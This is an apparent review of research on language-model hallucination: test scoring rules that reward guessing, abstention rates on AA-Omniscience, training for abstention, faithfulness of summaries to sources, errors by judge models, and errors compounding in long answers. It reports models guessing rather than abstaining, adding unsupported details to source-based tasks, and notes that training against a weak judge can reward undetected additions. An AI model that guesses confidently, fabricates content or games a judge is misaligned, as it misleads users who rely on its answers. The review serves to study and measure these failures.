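Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a model that is only 5% confident should still answer, because it gains 0.05 points on average and loses nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine use this rule. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for an abstention, but may give less than it would for a decent answer that contains a falsehood. If developers choose training methods by their scores on such tests,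 they will tend to select models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right expects to score p − L(1 − p) if it answers. This is positive only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

Abstaining always scores zero. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) The table gives the expected score for an answer at three levels of confidence.

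| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions of existing tests to include such a threshold. If the penalty for a wrong answer isn't stated, no single policy is best, and a cautious model may score lower than one that guesses more, simply because the designers chose a low penalty. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues also argue that new tests of confabulation won't help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

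The mathematics of this argument is simple and correct. It is harder to say how much of the guessing in today's models it explains, since developers also train on human preferences and many other goals. There is good evidence that guessing depends at least partly on training choices. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini had almost the same accuracy as o4-mini on SimpleQA but gave about a third as many wrong answers. But the full gpt-5-thinking guessed far more often than the mini version, even though three of the four people who wrote the preprint worked at OpenAI.

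Instructions may also affect guessing. The main experiment in the *Nature* version put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models with different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the code. Using the same questions throughout means the experiment can separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. Even when the instructions include a general warning against wrong answers, many models guess on most of the questions they can't answer.

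### AA-Omniscience in 2025

That warning is part of AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues that introduced the guess rate. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without documents or tools.

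The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by always abstaining.

The table shows four of the models. The error shares, and the guess rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, follow from the published figures.

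| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had equal accuracy, so the 10-point difference in their shares of wrong answers comes entirely from how often they guessed instead of declining to answer.

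Among models with published sizes, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the guess rate didn't consistently fall. Some small models, including a 9-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron, did unusually well on the net score. Llama 3.1 405B also beat several newer models that were better at most other tasks. These results suggest that size mainly determines how many questions a model can answer, and that training determines whether it guesses at the rest. But the sample mixes developers and training methods, which could hide a modest effect of size on guessing.

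### Guess rates in late 2026

In October 2026, the firm released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The page gives a guess rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. The firm's October article "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." gives a guess rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

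A model's accuracy follows from its net score and guess rate. If a is the accuracy, g the guess rate and s the net score divided by 100, then s = a − (1 − a)g, and so

a = (s + g)/(1 + g)

For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or about 65% right. Half of the remaining 35% were wrong, or about 17% of the total. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest published accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies about 22% wrong.

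| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 69% | 22% |

Of these three models, the ones that know more also give more wrong answers. If Claude Opus 5.5 had guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Carbon, its error share would have been about 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a guess rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to the firm's article "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...".

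Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. It is the better model unless a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. I expect wrong answers to be well above that threshold for most factual questions, but someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Claude Opus 5.5 for its extra right answers.

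Accuracy rose from 36% for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) to 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), on a harder set of questions. The guess rate stayed at about half, so the error share fell from 31% to 17% because the newer model knew more. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the gain in knowledge may come from data or training as well as parameters.

### Training for abstention and its cost

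One way to train a model to abstain is to ask it each training question several times, replace the target answer with "I don't know" for questions it usually gets wrong, and train it on the result. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, using the scoring rule above. Both methods can teach a model to use signals it already has about whether its answer is right. They work poorly if those signals barely separate right answers from wrong ones, because the model then withholds many right answers for each error it avoids.

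Shen used 200 questions with known answers to try to find a confidence threshold for each model above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%.

One of the three was Qwen 2.5 14B on TruthfulQA. Without a threshold, it answered every question and got 21.5% wrong. With the threshold, it answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell from 21.5% to about 6% of all questions, but right answers fell from 78.5% to about 37%. The model lost 2.7 right answers for every wrong one it avoided, so the threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

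A simple correction to the stated numbers can't reduce this problem. For example, if a model's answers are right about 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the 95% can be changed to 70%. Shen found that such corrections cut calibration error to as little as 0.02. But they don't change how the answers rank by confidence, so withholding a given number of the least confident answers still removes the same ones. The model needs a better signal of which answers are correct, either from its internal state or from further training.

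Some training methods improve the confidence signal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes CalibSFT, which trains models on examples of well-calibrated stated confidence. It also improved confidence based on token probabilities, raising the separation score from 0.84 to 0.88 on tests like those in training, and reduced calibration error based on repeated attempts from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar tests. A method in *The Illusion of Certainty* made stated confidence rise with accuracy as models grew, instead of staying near 100%, and brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to leading models in calibration.

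Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning may help larger models less. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, this reward cut the calibration error of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.39 to 0.15, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the error barely changed, from 0.174 to 0.167, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. These figures come from single training runs on mathematics, where a model can check its work, so they may not carry over to factual questions. The paper's own method did better than this reward at every size.

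### The internal balance between answering and abstaining

Models sometimes guess even though they have a usable internal signal that they should abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each response, they compared the model's score for the most likely token to begin an answer with its score for the most likely token to begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". The higher score predicted whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

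The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. But the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

To find where this balance arises, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head and feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in each layer. They tuned the dials to make the model answer when it should and abstain otherwise. Then they added pressure to turn every dial up, and separately to turn every dial down. The components that mattered were those whose dials resisted the pressure, about 5% of the total in a typical model.

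Components that promote answering were more concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tended to act later, when the lean toward an answer was often too strong for them to reverse. Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate the false answers, whereas equally extreme strengthening of the answering components almost eliminated abstentions.

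The components that favor answering also seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, the models became more likely to answer, not less, and much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Dividing the components into two opposing groups is therefore probably too simple.

A small classifier that used the activity of all these components was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. It cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, as the other figures imply, false answers fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from recovering answers that the model would have withheld. The classifier also helped on two unfamiliar sets of questions and in models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

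These experiments cover questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so they don't show what happens when a model guesses a real birthday that it never stored. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that may come closer to that case, which traced some confabulations to components that respond to familiar names, sometimes even when the model has stored too little about the person to answer.

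## Unsupported additions to a source text

A model that summarizes a report or transcript, describes a table, or extracts clauses from a contract doesn't need to recall the facts, because they are in its prompt. Models still add details that the source doesn't contain, even when the source is correct and the instructions forbid outside knowledge. Researchers call an output faithful if the source supports everything in it.

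### Contradictions and additions

Suppose a press release announces that a phone will go on sale in Germany in May for €400. A summary that gives the price as €500 contradicts the source, while one that adds a June release in France makes a claim the source neither supports nor rules out.

Many papers call the first error an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one. Bang and colleagues call both intrinsic, because both depart from the input, and use "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Two papers that report a rate of extrinsic hallucination may therefore have counted different things.

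A model adds unsupported details because it chooses each token using both the source and the patterns it learned in training. It will usually copy a detail that the source gives, but when the source leaves one out, the model can add what similar texts typically say. News items about new products usually include a launch date, so a model may supply one when a press release has none.

Typical details can also replace ones that the source gives. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model describing a photograph of a mural by Kay Rosen. The model described the artist's signature as small white letters in the bottom right corner of the painting, but the name is in black below the painting. Painters often sign in a corner, so the model probably described a typical painting at that point.

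An addition may be true and mislead no one, as when an article mentions the mayor of Lyon and the summary calls Lyon a French city. But a lawyer who asks what a witness statement contains can't use even a true addition, because the witness didn't say it. Larger models know more, so their additions are probably true more often, but a strict test of faithfulness still counts true additions as errors.

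### An exponential decline with size

The most direct study of model size is by Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*. They trained 19 existing models further to turn structured data into short texts, then measured how often the texts departed from the data. The title refers to an exponential decline in these departures as models get larger. The models came from three families: Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters), OPT (130 million to 13 billion) and BLOOM (560 million to 7 billion). The five datasets cover restaurants (E2E), video games (ViGGO), Wikipedia tables (WikiTableText) and facts from knowledge graphs (WebNLG and DART).

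Four automatic metrics scored each text for consistency with its data from 0 to 1, and inconsistency is 1 minus that score. Mahapatra and colleagues compared two curves, where x is the number of parameters (apparently in billions) and the other letters are constants fitted to the results:

exponential: inconsistency = C·e^(βx) + D

power law: inconsistency = A·x^α + B

Both curves fall toward a floor, D or B. Under the power law, the inconsistency above the floor shrinks by the same fraction each time the model doubles in size. Under the exponential, it shrinks by the same fraction with each added billion parameters, so the curve reaches its floor much sooner.

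The researchers first checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. They then used an F-test to check whether the curve explained the results better than a flat average (p < 0.05). If both curves passed, they chose the better one with Vuong's test, which compares how probable each curve makes the data (p < 0.005). The exponential curve fit better in nearly every case for Pythia and OPT. For BLOOM, both curves often failed the F-test, possibly because BLOOM had only five model sizes.

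Most of the decline happened by 3 to 4 billion parameters. The fitted β mostly lay between −1.8 and −0.6. Even at −0.6, the slowest of these rates, a model with 4 billion parameters has only 9% of the removable inconsistency left, and one with 12 billion has less than 0.1%. According to this curve, making such a model larger would barely reduce the inconsistency that remains.

This result is weak evidence about current assistants because the models are small and old, and the texts average only 14 to 34 words. No person checked the scores, so part of the floor may come from faithful texts that the metrics scored too low.

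The decline also depended on how the models chose their tokens. The main results use random sampling, but when the models took the most probable token each time or searched for the most probable sequence, inconsistency rose with size on the restaurant and video-game datasets. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that larger models may have overfitted to these narrow subjects or reproduced errors in the training texts. Some of the decline under sampling may also have occurred because larger models give unlikely tokens less probability, so random sampling produces fewer errors.

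### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, a company that sells document-search systems, has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores on its original 1,000 articles, so Vectara replaced those articles with more than 7,700 others from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, make no inferences, and keep the summary below 20% of the passage's length. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

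Rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and did not rank in the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b all exceeded 10%.

Longer and more technical articles generally produced higher rates. Length may matter partly because a longer article allows a longer summary, and a single unsupported claim is enough for the whole summary to be counted as wrong. If 1% of claims were unsupported, a summary with 10 claims would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 40 claims about a 33% chance. A model that writes short summaries has an advantage for the same reason.

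### FACTS Grounding

In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, models summarize, rewrite or answer questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to rely only on the document. Two language models judge each response, and each passes it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

The FACTS judges also fail responses that avoid errors by saying too little. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the source but fails because it doesn't explain the drop. Vectara excludes only outright refusals, which it reports separately.

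FACTS also tests the same models on questions they must answer from memory, so its results show how closely knowledge and faithfulness are correlated. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed for nine of the 15 models Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
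| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

A model's accuracy from memory is only loosely related to its grounding, meaning how well it sticks to a document it is given. GPT-5 mini got just 16% of the memory questions right but did far better than o3 on grounding. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which announced these results, highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55% fewer with web search. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower on grounding.

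A "mini" or "Flash" version is presumably smaller than the full model. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 40 points on the memory test and 11 on the grounding test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, the gaps were 33 and 4 points. This fits the idea that size improves knowledge much more than faithfulness, although the memory test exaggerates the contrast. Its designers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer, which favors unusually knowledgeable models.

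### Do reasoning models add more?

Vectara's results suggest that reasoning models hallucinate more, since all the models it identifies as reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%. But most of those models differ in many other ways from the models with the lowest rates. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison because they share the same 671-billion-parameter base model, and R1 was trained for reasoning. Vectara found that R1 hallucinates more than V3.

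In another of the company's tests, by contrast, three models that reason before answering had lower rates than several that don't. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates on a mixture of summaries, question answering and data descriptions, with a different judge. Two of the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, had the lowest rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%. The third, a later version of R1, had a rate of 9.8%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, which don't reason first. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a lower rate (17.0%) than a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion (20.7%), so size didn't determine the order here either.

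On FACTS, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored below GPT-4.1, but the later reasoning model GPT-5 scored 24 points above it. So reasoning doesn't seem to make models unfaithful by itself, but some ways of training for it probably do, perhaps because they reward a model for inferring things it wasn't told. Such inference is useful in mathematics, but some tasks forbid it, and a detector may flag it even when it is sound. The effect could be smaller in tasks that allow some interpretation.

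A model's rank on one of these tests does not reliably predict its rank on another. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four of 15 models on FACTS, but on Vectara's leaderboard Gemini 3 Pro was outside the top 25 and GPT-5's hallucination rate was more than three times the lowest. The tests use different documents, instructions and judges.

### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared the ratings of several possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages imply that people considered 252 of the responses faithful and 68 unfaithful. The table gives the results as counts for the two judges that FACTS now uses and the three it used before.

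| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (former) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (former) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (former) | 19 | 54 |

As judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the unfaithful responses and GPT-5 missed a third. Approving every response would have matched human judgments 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, but would have caught no unfaithful responses. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful responses.

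The judges' errors make the scores hard to interpret. If the error rates were the same for every model, a model that was always faithful would score about 78%, and one that was never faithful would still score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% would then be close to perfect. But o3 and o4-mini scored below 42%, so either the error rates vary between models or the judges failed many of these two models' responses for not answering the request. The errors also shrink the differences between models, which partly explains why size seems to have little effect on grounding. The true gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could be two or three times the published 11 points.

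Changing the judges can change scores more than changing the model. The first version of FACTS used the same documents and requests but different judges, and its top score at launch was 83.6% (Google DeepMind, 2024). LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently on that version, but the model scored 69.9% with the new judges. The old judges detected only 15–29% of unfaithful responses, so they probably missed many of the errors behind the drop.

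Specialized detectors have similar trouble. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, another collection of scores, reports March 2026 results for several detectors on answers that models based on supplied documents. Every answer that Vectara's detector flagged was faulty, but it caught only 27% of the faulty answers. The best detector listed, RT4CHART, caught 72%, and about 15% of its flags were false alarms. If Vectara's detector misses as much on Vectara's own leaderboard, the true rates there are considerably higher than the published ones. The ranking of the models could still be right if the detector misses a similar share of each model's faulty answers.

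*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara, reports that both detectors and language-model judges still struggle. It introduces FaithJudge, the judge used for the poster's figures. Before assessing a new output, FaithJudge is given examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The paper reports that this substantially improves judgments, but people have to mark the examples first, which is difficult for private or newly written documents.

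### Legal work

In professional work, sources are long and there is little tolerance for unsupported additions. Harvey, a company that makes AI systems for law firms, has built a benchmark of tasks such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover. Each task has a closed set of client documents and an average of about 50 criteria covering facts, conclusions, citations and formatting.

A response can meet every criterion and still contain an invented clause or date, because the criteria mostly describe what should be there. To catch such additions, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks all the work against the source documents, and a material hallucination (one that matters to the task) reduces the task's score to zero. The change followed studies in which Harvey found that hallucinations strongly affected which outputs lawyers preferred.

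Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs the benchmark without a separate hallucination check, but it shows that even high-scoring models fail at least one criterion on most tasks. In November 2026 the best of 44 models, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks without a failure. If failures were independent and every task had 50 criteria, that share would be only about 15%, so the failures cluster in some tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.3% of the tasks without a failure. Many of the failures will be omissions or poor judgment, and these figures don't show how many involve unsupported statements.

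Scores here also depend heavily on the setup. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in July, with 14.2% of tasks completed, before the hallucination check existed. In the Vals version, which uses different tools and judges, the later Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0% and ranked 37th.

### Checking, quoting and training

Because the source is available, a second program can check an output against it without outside knowledge. The program usually splits the output into sentences or single claims, looks for a passage in the source that supports each one, and flags, rewrites or deletes those without support. Checking each claim is more useful than giving a verdict on the whole text because the user learns which sentence to look up.

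Checking many sentences also multiplies false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences, about a third of faithful 20-sentence summaries will have at least one sentence flagged. This does little harm if a person reviews the flagged sentences, but automatic deletion would gradually remove correct content. A checker that compares each claim with one passage at a time will also reject claims that draw on several passages, such as a total of figures from three pages.

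A developer can instead have the model copy out the relevant passages before it answers. An ordinary text search can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the source, so this step needs no judge. Quoting also gives the model a chance to detect that the source doesn't contain what the user asked for. The model can still make errors when it uses the quotations to write its answer, such as describing an accurately quoted clause as stricter than it is.

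Training can make models more faithful without making them larger. Harvey trained GLM-5.2, an open model, to extract information from large sets of documents, rewarding concise answers and precise citations. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality than the strongest other models Harvey tried, at about a tenth of the cost. It learned to abstain when a question didn't apply to a document, and to cite the passage that supported its answer instead of adding unnecessary citations. Harvey reported these figures for its own product, and the test used the same kind of task as the training.

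The quality of the judge also limits this approach. If the reward comes from a judge that misses half of all unfaithful responses, training can favor additions that the judge doesn't detect. Rewards for exact quotations are harder to exploit, but they cover only the part of faithfulness that a text search can confirm.

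## Errors that accumulate in long answers

A biography or a legal overview can contain dozens of factual claims, any of which could be wrong. A model also computes each token from everything it has written so far, including its mistakes, so one false claim can lead to others in the same answer.

### How small error rates add up

If each of an answer's n claims is true with probability p, and errors are independent, all n claims are true with probability pⁿ. The table shows how often an answer would contain no errors.

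| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Strong models can reach the middle row on easy material. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 models have an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, a set of prompts about well-documented topics. At that rate, almost two-thirds of answers with 100 claims would contain at least one error.

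Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how many claims a model can make before its chance of a flawless answer falls to one half. If each claim is correct with probability p, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 claims at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage, so an improvement that looks minor on short questions can matter a great deal in long answers.

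Real errors are not independent, and if they cluster, more answers are flawless than the table suggests, because the same number of errors falls in fewer answers. Even so, the error rate per claim can make answers seem more reliable than they are. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of the thinking version's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

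### False claims that lead to more

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In such separate conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false justifications, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Most of the false justifications therefore resulted from the initial wrong answer rather than from missing knowledge.

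The questions made this kind of failure likely because they were too hard to answer in a single step, yet the models almost always began with "Yes" or "No". When prompted to think step by step, the models made no errors on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime number questions. Models that think before answering should make this kind of error much less often.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of earlier mistakes more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

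Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were more accurate after a long history that contained no errors, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate when the history was full of mistakes. Qwen 3 models with thinking switched on did not, possibly because their thinking text didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The task shows that models can imitate the unreliability of their earlier answers, but because it involves sums, it doesn't measure how often this happens with facts.

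In conversations, false references can persist. Fan and colleagues put questions on law, research, medicine and coding to models, and had another model ask two follow-up questions. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later, and error rates rose over the conversation in the three subjects that required references. In coding they fell, because the follow-up questions were usually narrower. Larger models still made fewer errors overall: the average rate was 85% for GPT-5 nano, 76% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for GPT-5. (The rates are high because the questions are deliberately hard, and a claim counts as false if its source doesn't support it.)

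### Running out of well-known facts

Later parts of an answer may also be less accurate because a model tends to give the best-known facts first, so a longer answer needs more obscure ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this explanation with snowballing, using biographies written by GPT-4o. When the requested length rose from 100 words to 500, the share of true claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%.

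To test for snowballing, researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The share of true claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over all the later sentences, it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. Length alone also made little difference. A section on a person's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life.

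The number of topics mattered more. When the model wrote 400 words on one part of someone's life, it made more errors than when it split the 400 words between two parts. For early life and career, 86.0% of claims were true with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. This supports the idea that the model made more errors as it ran out of facts it could recall reliably.

The evidence comes from one model, and the test for snowballing may have been too weak, because few later claims depend on a date of birth, whereas a wrong profession or university could affect a whole paragraph. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a rising error rate within an answer as proof that earlier errors cause later ones.

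### Do larger models deteriorate faster?

*Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 paper by Kushal Chakrabarti, argues that errors accumulate in long answers. It tests Qwen 3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, two OLMo 3 models and three Llama models, all with thinking off. The models wrote about 64 people (FActScore), answered 401 prompts on a broad range of topics (LongFact++) and wrote about 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations). Claude split the answers into claims and checked each one, using web search for FActScore and LongFact++ and a fixed collection of web pages for WildHallucinations.

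Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to the error rate from the start of an answer to its end. "Degradation" is the rise from start to end, divided by the starting rate. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 on LongFact++. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Parameters | Errors at start | Relative rise | Errors at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
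| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

From the beginning to the end of an answer, the largest model's error rate has by far the greatest relative rise, but it is lower than any smaller model's at both points. In percentage points, the rise is greatest at 4 billion parameters.

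Measuring degradation as a relative rise in error rate also limits how much small models can appear to degrade, because they start with high error rates. The paper's headline figure, that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size, compares a relative rise of 5.8% at 1.7 billion parameters with one of 229.6% at 32 billion, both on FActScore. But the smaller model started with an error rate of 90.1%, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11% even if every claim at the end had been false.

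Some of the effect remains when errors are measured by their odds (the number of false claims for each true one), a fairer measure because odds have no such ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds rose over the course of an answer by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest Qwen model, 2.7 at 4 billion parameters and 3.1 at 32 billion. On FActScore, though, the factor was slightly higher at 4 billion parameters (5.9) than at 32 billion (5.2).

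In every family and on every test, the largest model had a lower error rate at the end of its answers than the smallest, but a larger model sometimes did worse than the next size down. On FActScore, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at about 45% and the 14-billion-parameter one at 36%, though the uncertainty is wide, with relative rises of 230 ± 79% and 127 ± 60%. The WildHallucinations results are more concerning. From 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the error rate at the start of answers fell from 66% to 45%, while the rate at the end fell only from 88% to 85%. This is weak evidence because the test covered only 48 subjects, but it is consistent with the slow progress of larger models on rare facts.

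### The chance that one false claim follows another

Chakrabarti also counted how often a false claim came directly after a true claim and how often it came after another false one. The table covers only answers that contain both true and false claims, so it leaves out topics on which the model got every claim wrong.

| Parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
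| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with size because the error rate after a true claim falls by a larger proportion than the error rate after a false one. The difference between the two rates stays at about 20 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upward. Runs of false claims also get shorter. Across all answers, the first false claim in a run was followed directly by about six more on average in the smallest model and about two in the 8-billion-parameter model. In a smaller test where the models always chose the most probable token, the ratio peaked at 4 billion parameters instead of rising steadily.

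For a series of true and false claims, the difference between the two columns is roughly the correlation between neighboring claims. Zhao and colleagues measured this correlation in GPT-4o's biographies and found about 0.1, with almost no correlation between claims further apart. The figure of 0.2 for the Qwen models is probably somewhat inflated because it pools easy and hard topics. Neighboring claims may also be about the same obscure episode, so both could be false without one causing the other.

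### Bias, risk and an attempt to remove the cause

To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares each model with a larger one, which serves as a reference. For a possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p(x | model) − log p(x | reference)

Averaging over the tokens the model might choose, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

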